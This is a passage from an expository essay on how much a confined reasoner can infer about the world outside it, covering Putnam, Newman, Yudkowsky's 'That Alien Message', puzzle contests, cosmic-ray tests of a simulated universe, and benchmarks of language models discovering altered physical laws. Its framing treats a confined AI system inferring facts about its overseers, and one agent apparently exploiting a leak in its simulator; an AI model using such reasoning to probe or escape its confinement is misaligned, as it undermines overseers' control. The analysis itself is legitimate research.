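Thomas Nagel replied in 1986 that this is no comfort. If the argument works, the brain cannot express its doubt by saying "perhaps I am a brain in a vat", but it can still have the vague but true thought "perhaps I cannot even think the truth about what I am".

Putnam's argument still allows a naive confined system to refer to some things outside its world. The system's word for a person in its simulated world would not refer to its overseers, and it could not mean "laboratory" by any word it learned inside. But Putnam allowed that the brains' words might refer to whatever in the computer causes their experiences. By the same standard, W can refer to the real source of the delays, because that source causes them. Putnam also stipulated that nobody was sending the brains their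 experiences, whereas a confined system's overseers choose its inputs, so the system already has a causal connection with its overseers.

Informed systems raise a different question, which is whether words learned from people refer to the things those people talk about. In the same chapter, Putnam considered a machine that could only exchange text with people, and denied that its word "apple" would refer to apples. His earlier work suggests a reply. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. A language model learned its words from people who have seen apples and laboratories. Philosophers still dispute whether that connection is enough, but it is much closer than the one between Putnam's brains and their vats.

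### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman identified a more serious limit in his 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell's theory of knowledge. Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or relations are like in themselves. Newman pointed out that such a claim has almost no content.

Suppose somebody claims that the outer world contains four things related like the corners of a square, each linked to two others. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, so any four things have a relation with this structure. For a spoon, the Moon, a cat and a song, one such relation pairs the spoon with the Moon, the Moon with the cat, the cat with the song and the song with the spoon. The claim therefore implies only that the outer world contains at least four things.

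The philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out in 1985 that Ramsey's method has the same problem. If we keep a theory's terms for observations and replace all the others with variables, the resulting Ramsey sentence amounts to little more than the claim that the theory's observable predictions are correct and the world contains enough things to fill the roles.

The usual solution is to specify some of the relations as well as their structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, explaining that he had always assumed a connection in space and time between people's perceptions and the outside world. Lewis proposed counting only natural properties and relations, which correspond to real similarities between things, rather than arbitrary lists of pairs. Both solutions work by adding an assumption that goes beyond pure structure, and a reasoner would need some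 reason to trust it.

A naive confined system starts with a little more than pure structure. It has its own inputs and outputs, their order, and sometimes the experience of changing its inputs by changing its outputs. The sorting program receives a new batch only after returning the last one, so it can hold a batch back and find that the next one comes later. If it uses this same relation in its hypothesis about W, Newman's objection loses most of its force, because the hypothesis then has consequences that no arbitrary set of pairs would guarantee. For example, it predicts that holding back batches during the week will not move the slow stretch.

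In this way, the program could not learn what W is like apart from its effects on the input channel. Russell thought people are in much the same position with matter. They know in great detail what electric charge does, but physics does not describe what it is beyond that.

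## How much a few observations can reveal about an outer world

The number-sorting program has little evidence about the outside world except the timing of its batches. In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines humanity with much richer evidence and plenty of time to study it. He uses the story to argue that a sufficiently intelligent reasoner could learn far more from a few observations than most people would think possible.

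### Four million bits from the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, about one a second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits. The changes stop after seven weeks, leaving 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photo.

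Some structure is obvious almost immediately. The first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only seven places, and two series of 32 coin tosses would match that well only about once in 950 tries. Each block of 32 bits divides into groups of eight, and some values of these groups are more common than others, so a block seems to hold four numbers. The string nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture with rows of 512 blocks. But neighbouring blocks in a row are more alike than neighbouring blocks in a column, which would be odd in an ordinary picture.

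After years of work, two explanations remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one sort and two of another, or it may show a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show new students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224.

A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automata predict. The third grid shows how the movements accelerate, and the physicists have to make major changes to their equations. From the fifth grid on, the data look almost exactly as expected. Much later, people conclude that their own universe is probably running on a computer in that other world.

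Yudkowsky then claims that, in the real world, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that it might think of the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

### Short laws, halving and search

The claim assumes that the laws of physics are short, that each bit of data can halve the remaining possibilities, and that a reasoner can search through the simple hypotheses.

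The laws are plausibly short. The basic equations of general relativity and quantum theory fit on a page, even though working out their consequences can take a supercomputer. Suppose a program that states them takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. A small webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains over seven million bits before compression. If each bit halved the number of possible laws, about a thousandth of one frame would be enough to identify the right ones.

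But halving is the most that a bit can be expected to achieve, as Yudkowsky himself says. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. With probability p a 1 arrives and eliminates the rest, and with probability 1 − p a 0 arrives and eliminates the first group. On average, the bit eliminates

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

of the total probability. This is a half if p is 0.5, but only 2% if p is 0.99. After one frame of an apple on a lawn, most of the next frame is easy to predict. The random speckle from the camera's sensor is unpredictable, but it doesn't help either, because every hypothesis predicts it equally badly. The number of bits a reasoner receives is therefore a poor guide to how much it can learn about physics.

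Searching for the laws is harder than their short length suggests. A ray tracer is a program that draws a three-dimensional scene by following rays of light, which is roughly what a reasoner would need to explain a picture of an apple. Programmers have written one in only 64 bytes, but there are about 10¹⁵⁴ strings of that length. If every atom in the Milky Way tested one program every million seconds for a century, together they would test about 10⁷² programs, which is roughly the number of 30-byte strings.

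Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no machine can run, only to show how high the theoretical limit is. A real reasoner would have to assemble hypotheses from parts it already had. His example is Bernhard Riemann, who worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it. Similarly, mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen would still have invented vector spaces and projections. This is a good answer to the worry that a reasoner would lack the right concept. But mathematicians have invented far more geometries than any one world uses, so the reasoner would still need data to identify the right one.

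### Two apples and a webcam

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long reply to the claim about the apple. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames, and that it would need only a frame of an apple and a frame of grass to give general relativity a fairly high probability.

titotal agrees that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further than markings near its edge. Some disappear round one side while others appear on the opposite side. A reasoner could infer from this that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions.

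A third frame makes it possible to measure acceleration. If the apple's heights in three successive frames are y₁, y₂ and y₃, then y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ is its acceleration multiplied by the square of the time between frames. At 30 frames a second, with a millimetre to each pixel, the result is about 11 pixels downwards. A reasoner that knew neither the frame rate nor the scale could not convert that figure into metres per second squared. More frames would mostly confirm the figure, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000.

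Newton's law contains much more than that number. It implies that any two masses attract each other, including two apples. titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

The post gives the force between the apples as about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which is close enough, but then gives the same figure for the acceleration in metres per second squared. Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten times as much. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not the five days given in the post. In ten seconds each would move 1.3 nanometres, not a tenth of a nanometre.

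The argument still holds by a wide margin after the correction. If a pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel, and a falling apple doesn't stay in view for the ten seconds it would take to move that far towards the other. Over three frames, each apple would move towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help, because two apples side by side also change the airflow around each other, which could push them together.

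A reasoner that did not know about the Earth might even count the video as evidence against Newton's law, since the apples fall side by side without approaching each other. To explain the fall by attraction, it would have to suppose an object out of view about 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple. Simpler explanations would be that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate, that the ground exerts a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

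The video also could not show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the Earth's gravity is only three parts in ten million weaker one metre higher up. General relativity's corrections to the apple's fall are even smaller, around one part in a billion.

titotal concludes that physicists discovered these laws by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment they had built for the purpose. Henry Cavendish, who had earlier produced the unexplained bubble of argon, measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798. He used balls of about 160 kilograms, hung the smaller ones from a delicate balance, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Nobody could carry out such an experiment by accident while filming an apple. The blade of grass has the opposite problem, because too many unknowns affect how it bends, including its mass, its density and the structure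 of its cells.

Near the end, the post reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics. Neither Newton's law nor general relativity was in the software, so nobody could have derived either from those images. A webcam's owner could deceive a superintelligence in the same way. The example shows that a picture can look right without depending on the laws in question, though not that film of a real apple would contain equally little information about them.

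### Considering, believing and predicting pixels

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim point out that considering a hypothesis is different from believing it. He wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, and allowed that Newtonian mechanics might rank higher. titotal anticipates this reading and objects that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that the important question is whether the reasoner learned anything useful from the frames.

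By Bayes's rule, if two hypotheses give the data the same probability, the data don't change the ratio between the hypotheses' probabilities. Suppose a constant downward acceleration takes 100 fewer bits to describe than general relativity together with an unseen Earth. General relativity then starts with about 10⁻³⁰ times the prior probability of the simpler hypothesis, and that ratio is unchanged after three frames in which both predict the same positions. A reasoner that lists every short hypothesis would have considered general relativity before the first frame arrived, so on this reading the claim is true whether or not the reasoner sees the apple.

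There is also disagreement about which theory is simpler. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write in school notation and is far easier to program. But a reasoner equally familiar with flat and curved geometry might not regard flat space as the natural starting point. It might also judge simplicity by the length of a law rather than the time needed to compute it. Which theory is simpler depends on the language in which the reasoner writes its hypotheses, and three frames are not enough to determine that language.

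Yudkowsky's best support may be that heavy and light things fall at the same rate, exactly as they would seem to in an accelerating spaceship. A webcam could show this, at least roughly. Einstein noticed the similarity in 1907, and it was the starting point for general relativity. But he already had special relativity to build on, and he still needed eight more years to complete the theory.

An image holds much more information than the path of a falling apple, so an analysis that concentrates on the fall may underestimate what a reasoner could learn. Shadows show where the light comes from, a water droplet bends light, and the distortion near the edges of the picture depends on the lens. A reasoner might infer electromagnetism from optics, and then relativity from electromagnetism, without measuring gravity. But an ordinary camera records only three numbers for each pixel, for red, green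 and blue, which are too few to reconstruct the full spectrum of the light. Getting from optics to relativity would also take many steps, and nobody has shown that a few frames contain enough information for each of them.

Another problem for the claim is that a hypothesis has to predict pixels, so it must describe the laws of physics as well as a camera, its position on a planet, and how it turns light into numbers. Identifying a particular cubic metre and second in the observable universe takes only about 330 bits. Describing the camera and its surroundings could take far more, and a reasoner looking for the shortest overall description might accept stranger laws if they made these simpler to describe.

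More data can justify a longer description. Suppose that real physics, with everything needed to connect it to the pixels, takes eight million bits more to describe than a crude program that draws a red blob moving down a screen. If the physics predicts shadows and reflections well enough to save 1,000 bits on every frame, it becomes the better hypothesis after 8,000 frames, which is less than five minutes of video. But if the frames are so similar that the saving shrinks by 1% with each one, the total saving never exceeds 100,000 bits. Varied data would therefore be much more useful than a long recording of the same scene.

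The story's events support a more cautious claim than its moral. Its scientists receive millions of bits, wait ten years for each new grid, and have to revise their theory when the third one arrives. They also start with a complete science of their own. Yudkowsky is right that a theoretical limit offers little reassurance when it is so far above what people achieve. But the claim about three frames holds only if the frames contain measurable traces of the theory, and titotal gives good reasons to think they don't.

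### Messages that people tried to decode

In June 2022 a member of the online forum LessWrong tested the idea with a contest. Participants received a 16,760-byte file, described in the backstory as a possible message from aliens. They had two weeks to find the process that generated it and did so in two days.

Several people noticed a pattern that recurred every eight bytes. One of them recognised the standard format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Read that way, the file was a list of 2,095 numbers, beginning with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Others saw that many numbers were followed by their own negatives, and that some were half of an earlier number. These clues led to a rule that takes the next two unused numbers, x and y. If either has an absolute value above 2, the rule adds x/2 to the end of the list and moves along by one number. Otherwise, it adds xy + 1,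 x − y and y − x to the end and moves along by two. The winning program started with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and reproduced the file exactly.

The solvers had much in common with the puzzle's author. They used the same kind of computer and knew its number format. They also counted in tens, so 1.3 and 2.1 looked like deliberate choices, even though both have endless digits in binary. And they knew that somebody had written a short program and wanted them to find it. The file contained every step of the program's calculation, while a confined system would usually see only a few measurements of something much larger. The author later regretted using a standard format and thought the puzzle had been too easy, but still counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence.

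Another member posted a harder puzzle that same week. According to *Challenge* (2022), the new file also came from a short program, which used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists but took nearly ten minutes to run. Solvers could no longer rely on each number depending in a simple way on one or two earlier ones, as in the first puzzle. The author wrote that they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and nobody had posted a solution by May 2024. Few people seem to have tried, partly because the first contest had used up their enthusiasm, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence about what people can do. Still, the puzzle illustrates how a short process can be very hard to infer from its output.

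*Eavesdropping on Aliens*, also from 2022, was closer to the webcam case. It grew out of an argument about whether someone could work out an unfamiliar file's structure, and whether the best way to compress sensor data is to model the physical scene behind it. Participants received a file of 16,800,688 bits, supposedly from a radio transmission that aliens had sent by accident. After about an hour and a half, one participant opened the data as an image and recognised a piece of crystallised bismuth, a metal that forms rainbow-coloured steps.

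The same person then worked out nearly the whole format. The transmission began with 78 bits to synchronise the receiver, and the rest came in groups of seven, with the last bit of each group as an error check. Each pixel took up four groups. The colours followed the mosaic of red, green and blue filters used in ordinary digital cameras. The author had also added random noise, and the participant worked out its range.

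All this knowledge helped surprisingly little with compression. A general-purpose program reduced the original file to 760,584 bytes, and the best method based on the format reduced it to 712,439, which is 6% smaller. The noise alone accounted for about 465,000 bytes. The participant had no physical model of the crystal, and thought that for a single picture such a model would take more space than it saved. The person who set the puzzle admitted that the hard part was over once somebody could see the picture. Seeing it required human eyes, image software, and some idea of what bismuth looks like. Without these, a solver could still have found a grid in which neighbouring values are similar, but might not have known that it was a picture of anything.

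In a more elaborate test, people decoded a message without agreeing on what it meant. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes A Sign in Space, for which an artist, a programmer and a scientist composed an imaginary message from extraterrestrials. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent it to Earth. According to the European Space Agency, members of the public eventually found that it represented amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The organisers then invited people to interpret the message, and the artist said she was more interested in how they approached it than in the solution.

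The people who solved these puzzles were informed reasoners who knew about computers, cameras and chemistry and expected a message. Their success suggests that an informed system could identify a familiar format from a modest amount of data. It is much less relevant to a naive system, which would not even have the idea of a camera.

### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

The humans in the story come to suspect that they live in a simulation, and some physicists have asked how real people could test that idea. The best-known proposal, *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012), starts from the way physicists simulate the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. They use a grid because a computer cannot store a value for every point in continuous space. At the time, these simulated worlds were a few femtometres (millionths of a billionth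 of a metre) across, with grid points around a tenth of a femtometre apart.

The amount of computation such a simulation needs is roughly proportional to L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the simulated world and b is the spacing of the grid. Halving the spacing multiplies the computation by 64, so simulators with limited resources have a reason to use the coarsest grid they can. Beane and colleagues asked what people inside the simulation would notice.

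They would notice that directions are not all equivalent. In ordinary space, the energy E of a massless particle depends only on how much momentum it has. On a cubic grid it also depends on the particle's direction:

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2),

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the momentum along the three axes, in units that make the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) equal to 1. A particle whose momentum is 1/b has 92.5% of its normal energy if it moves along an axis, and 95.0% if it moves diagonally from corner to corner of a cube. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference between the two directions is only about three parts in a million. The best place to look is therefore among the particles with the highest energies.

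Those particles are cosmic rays from space. Physicists expect few protons to arrive above a certain energy, because more energetic ones collide with the faint radiation left over from the early universe and slow down. Observatories do see the number of cosmic rays fall at about this energy, called the Greisen–Zatsepin–Kuzmin cut-off. A grid also imposes a maximum energy, of around 1/b. Since cosmic rays reach the cut-off, the grid's maximum cannot be lower, so Beane and colleagues conclude that 1/b must be at least about 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The spacing is then at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, or 10⁻²⁷ metres.

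The paper gives the cut-off as 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, about ten times too high. A review by Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) in *The Search for Technosignatures* gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, or 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV. The bound was only a rough estimate, so this correction changes it little.

Other measurements set much weaker limits. Two ways of determining the strength of electromagnetism agree closely enough to put 1/b above about 4 × 10⁸ GeV. In 2012, the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, differed slightly from the theoretical prediction. If a grid had caused the whole difference, 1/b would have been about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV, which the other bounds rule out. The difference disappeared in 2025, when theorists revised the prediction with the help of calculations on a grid.

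If the grid itself set the limit on cosmic-ray energies, the directions of the most energetic rays would form a cubic pattern in the sky. Nobody has reported such a pattern. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has found that very energetic cosmic rays are somewhat more common from one side of the sky than from the other, but a cubic grid would affect opposite directions equally. If the spacing were much smaller than the bound, the ordinary cut-off would hide the pattern. The spacing could be that small, because the bound is about a hundred million times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail.

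These results depend on a bold assumption by Beane and colleagues, that the simulators use a rigid cubic grid and whichever standard method of putting matter on it needs the least computation, without the corrections physicists already use to reduce errors. They concede that probably only the very earliest simulations of a universe would be so crude, and that better methods would hide most of the traces. They also assume that somebody will find a way to simulate gravity and the weak nuclear force on a grid, which nobody had managed at the time. They argue more generally that simulators with finite resources cannot make the grid spacing zero, so "there always remains the possibility for the simulated to discover the simulators". That possibility may be of no practical use if the traces are too small to detect with any instrument the simulated people could build.

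Even a clear cubic pattern would not identify any simulators. It would show that space has a grid, which would be a new law, but the grid could be natural, as some physicists have proposed. Faulty instruments could also mislead people. One physicist considered a grid as a possible explanation for the OPERA experiment's faulty neutrino timings.

Vidal and colleagues still list the cosmic-ray test among the possible signs of a simulation, along with several later proposals. In 2017 Campbell and colleagues suggested looking for glitches, such as unexplained drifts in the constants of nature or brief violations of conservation laws. Another proposal concerns quantum mechanics, in which a particle may have no definite state until somebody measures it. In 2021 Hamieh compared this to a video game that saves computation by drawing only what the player can see.

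These later ideas are much harder to test than the grid. Quantum indeterminacy was already known, so explaining it as a way to save computing power predicts nothing new unless someone also works out where the saving should fail. "Glitches" could cover almost any anomaly, including one that a new law of physics would explain. The cubic grid is a better hypothesis because it predicts a particular pattern at particular energies, although it describes only one way of building a simulation. titotal makes the opposite assumption, that simulators would program only the simplest laws they needed. In that case, there might be no deeper physics for the people inside to find, and the physics they did find could be very different from that of the simulators' world.

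## How well AI systems find hidden structure

Nobody can check what a superintelligence would infer from a falling apple, but researchers can build small worlds with unfamiliar laws, let an AI system experiment in them, and compare its conclusions with the laws they wrote. The systems tested are language models, which already know a great deal of physics.

### Twenty-two worlds with altered laws

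In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues built 22 worlds of this kind. In one, attraction decays exponentially beyond a certain distance. In another, the force alternates between attraction and repulsion. Others have a steady drift in one direction, particles that never appear in the data, or an extra dimension that changes the force at short range.

The instructions tell the model that it is in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours. In each round it chooses where to put test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and a simulator returns slightly noisy results. The model can also propose a formula and have a program fit its constants. After at most 16 rounds it must submit a short written explanation and a Python program that predicts how particles move.

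An answer passes only if it does well on two scores. The program's error on new trajectories must be less than 10% of their variance. The explanation must score at least 9 out of 10 from another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which compares it with a description written by people. Each model had five attempts at every world. These are some of the results:

| | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five | Average explanation score (out of 1) | Typical prediction error (relative to variance) |
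|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 14.1 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only a month apart, in March and April 2026, so scores on this test can rise very quickly.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, but its prediction errors kept shrinking. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants.

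The explanation score is imperfect, as one published example suggests. Qwen3.5 reported an inverse-square force with a strength of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost exact. The judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 because it did not mention the "fractional Laplacian", an unusual operator that the designers had used to define the force. In two dimensions, one such operator produces exactly an inverse-square force with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. If this world used that operator, the answer was right in every respect that an experiment could test.

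### A world with hidden matter

The hardest worlds were those with hidden particles, several species of particle or extra dimensions. In one of them, 20 visible particles and ten hidden ones pull on five test particles. The model receives data on the visible and test particles but controls only the test particles, which exert no pull themselves. To solve this world, it would have to calculate the pull of the visible particles, subtract it from the total, and work out what could cause the rest. Urbain Le Verrier had the same task with Uranus, but he could not control the planet's position.

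GPT-5.5 submitted a law with no hidden particles, in which the visible particles swing around the centre as if on springs. In this law, each visible particle attracts the test particles, and a separate spring-like force pulls the test particles towards the centre. The model's predicted positions were typically off by about 4.7 units, and the judge gave the explanation 2 out of 10.

The spring reasonably described an effect whose cause GPT-5.5 had missed. In this two-dimensional world, the pull of a single particle is inversely proportional to distance. If hidden matter is spread evenly around the centre, the amount within a distance r grows as r², so its pull at that distance grows as r²/r = r, as a spring's does. GPT-5.5's formula also gave the visible particles and the test particles similar pulls toward the centre, starting from about 0.065 and 0.085 per unit of distance. One cloud of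 unseen matter could have explained both pulls, but the formula contained two unexplained terms, like the empirical term Ernest Brown added to his theory of the Moon.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently, usually by making the visible particles' pull stronger until it matched the motion of distant test particles. In one run it found that a test particle close to the others was accelerating 6.7 times as much as the visible matter could explain, and it attributed this to noise and chaotic motion. Neither model proposed hidden sources in any run.

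Both models already had the concept they needed. Dark matter must have appeared many times in their training text, and the instructions included a warning to expect strange laws. In Gerhard Schurz's terms, they failed at a selective abduction, which required only inferring a new instance of a familiar kind.

In another world, 30 fixed particles look alike but belong to three species, two that attract with different strengths and one that repels. In all ten of their runs, the two models used the same strength for every particle. In two of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 inferred from the data that the strengths differed, but discarded the result as overfitting (mistaking random scatter for a pattern). Neither model placed a test particle close to an isolated source, which would have measured that source's strength directly.

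### Noticing and then doing nothing

Wiemann and colleagues also examined 50 runs, all in the 11 public worlds, in which one of the two strongest models had failed the prediction test. The model failed to extract the relevant signal from the data in only one run. In 15 it extracted the signal but drew the wrong conclusion, in 10 it encountered a contradiction and did not act on it, in 8 it never considered the right class of law, and in 16 it had the right idea but wrote faulty code. The counts are rough because Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own, and had to choose one cause for each run. They still suggest that these models notice anomalies much more reliably than they explain them.

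The choice of experiment determines whether there is an anomaly to notice. In the world where attraction alternates with repulsion, Claude Opus 4.7 saw the velocities swing back and forth in one run, measured for longer, and found the law in four rounds. In another run, it began in almost the same way but concluded early that the force was constant. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, in which the force hardly changed, so every result agreed with the wrong law.

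A larger study found the same weakness in other sciences. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, including identifying dissolved ions and working out hidden electrical circuits. They labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and recorded how the steps depended on one another. The system obtained a result and carried on without using it in 68% of all runs, and in 60% of runs on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Contrary evidence led to a change of belief in 26% of runs, and several independent tests supported the same hypothesis in only 7%.

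Those models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) are now old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. A written record may also omit reasoning that affected the answer. But *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a similar gap in its own runs, where an agent that planned its work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence without stating a belief and revising it.

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better software around the model cannot solve the problem alone. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. But they compared only two fairly similar kinds of software, and a later result suggests the opposite.

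### Forcing a model to keep its rivals

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model keep several competing explanations at once. Each is a diagram of causes and effects, with an equation for every link and, if necessary, hidden variables. The model looks for the experiment for which the explanations' predictions differ most, and records those predictions before it gets the result. It then turns the errors into short rules about what an explanation must account for, and revises the diagrams. It keeps a revision only if the revision also fits the earlier data.

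With this method, GPT-5.5 passed 56.4% of the worlds in one attempt and 63.6% within five, compared with 7.3% and 27.3% with the ordinary procedure. GPT-5.4's one-attempt pass rate rose from 1.9% to 38.1%. Each comparison used the same model, so the procedure made a large difference. When random experiments replaced the chosen ones, GPT-5.5's average explanation score fell from 75% to 47%. With only one explanation at a time, it was 63%.

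These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the original study. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary GPT-5.5 did much worse than the original study's, and their agent could run for far more than 16 rounds. Their five-attempt scores are all whole numbers of elevenths, which suggests that they used only the 11 public worlds. If so, GPT-5.5 passed seven and failed four. In the original study, both leading models failed every run in four of the public worlds, including those with hidden matter and with three species. GPT-5.5 may have failed the same four, but the totals aren't enough to tell.

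A success with this method would not show that the model can think of looking for unseen causes on its own, because adding a hidden variable is one of the four kinds of revision the method permits. A confined system would not get that hint unless its designers had built it in.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples closely resembles the loop George Smith describes in the history of gravity research. In the world where attraction decays exponentially, the agent had a simple inverse-distance force by round 9. This predicted too much pull at middle distances, and by round 30 the agent had added the exponential decay. Smaller errors then became visible at very short range. By round 59 the agent had removed them by replacing the distance r with √(r² + ε²), where ε is a small constant, which keeps the force finite when two particles meet.

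Zhao and colleagues compare this last change to a physicist's model of particles with a finite core, but it may have a more mundane explanation. Wiemann and colleagues had added a small softening term to their simulator to keep the calculations stable, which is usually done with a term of this form. If the agent found this term, it detected and used a leak, a trace of how people had programmed its world, but mistook it for a law of physics.

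Newer models have done better in some of these worlds. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write itself notes after each batch of experiments on what had worked and what had gone wrong. Its explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the world with alternating forces and from 0.58 to 0.92 in a world with a ring of particles. Neither world has hidden matter. The notes came from earlier runs in the same world, so some of the improvement may come from what the model had already learned about that world's law.

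### When nobody says that anything is hidden

Wiemann and colleagues told their models to look for a law, but a confined system would have to decide for itself that there was something to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested whether models can do this in a simulated room containing balls and boxes. The model could push, throw and carry objects and build simple instruments, and it was told only to explore freely. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics. In one version, two balls rise whenever they are close together. In another, a constant force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly turns the force off.

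To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs with altered laws, which is 7 out of 42. The other 11 models never did. The table shows how four of the 12 performed:

| | Law correct | Claims supported by experiments | Both | Average turns used (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39.3 |
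| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 10.9 |

Claude Opus 5 identified nearly as many laws as GPT-6-Astra but never supported all its claims well enough to satisfy the judge, another language model. The two would have scored similarly under a less demanding standard of evidence. GPT-6-Astra was careful but often stopped at a partial finding. In one room it showed that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but it did not find out how the attraction depended on distance or whether other red balls attracted each other too. Raising its limit to 500 turns did not help, because it still stopped after about 40.

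The room with the driven red ball shows how following up an anomaly can help. Both GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball unexpectedly start moving again. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its planned tests. GPT-6-Astra postponed its plan, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball also caused one, and found the law.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might have changed and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6% and it needed fewer turns, but it still missed most of the laws.

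The ordinary room tested for the opposite mistake, which is seeing an anomaly where there is none. Across all models, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports on this room because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of normal behaviour. One model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further across it, but the ball was already moving when the model pushed it. None of GPT-6-Astra's reports on this room were rejected, so its discoveries did not come from reporting anomalies everywhere.

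Most confined systems would also have fewer ways to experiment than these models did. In *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026), the system can only observe. It has a fixed budget, and more precise measurements use more of it. In one of the paper's worlds, an object becomes harder to accelerate in directions in which it has recently accelerated. The four Gemini models tested were all older than those in the free-exploration study, and their exploration was poorly organised. The final task is to predict a later state, so a good score would not show that the system had found the law.

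*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) also tests memory. Its longer tests have 12 to 16 stages, a notebook with just enough room for a summary, and a final question about something the system can no longer measure. A pilot model solved at most 40% of the sample problems on 13 of the 21 levels tried, and more than 60% on five.

### Why prediction is not enough

A system trained only to predict its inputs may keep only the hidden structure it needs to predict them. Vafa and colleagues, whose network predicted planetary orbits but implied nonsensical laws of force, found an especially clear example in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves without showing them a board, and the moves the networks suggested were legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves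 on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had kept the differences between boards that affect the next move and lost many of the others.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the orbit network's failure to the division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. By the end, its map of space was still too inaccurate for calculating the distances that the law of gravity requires.

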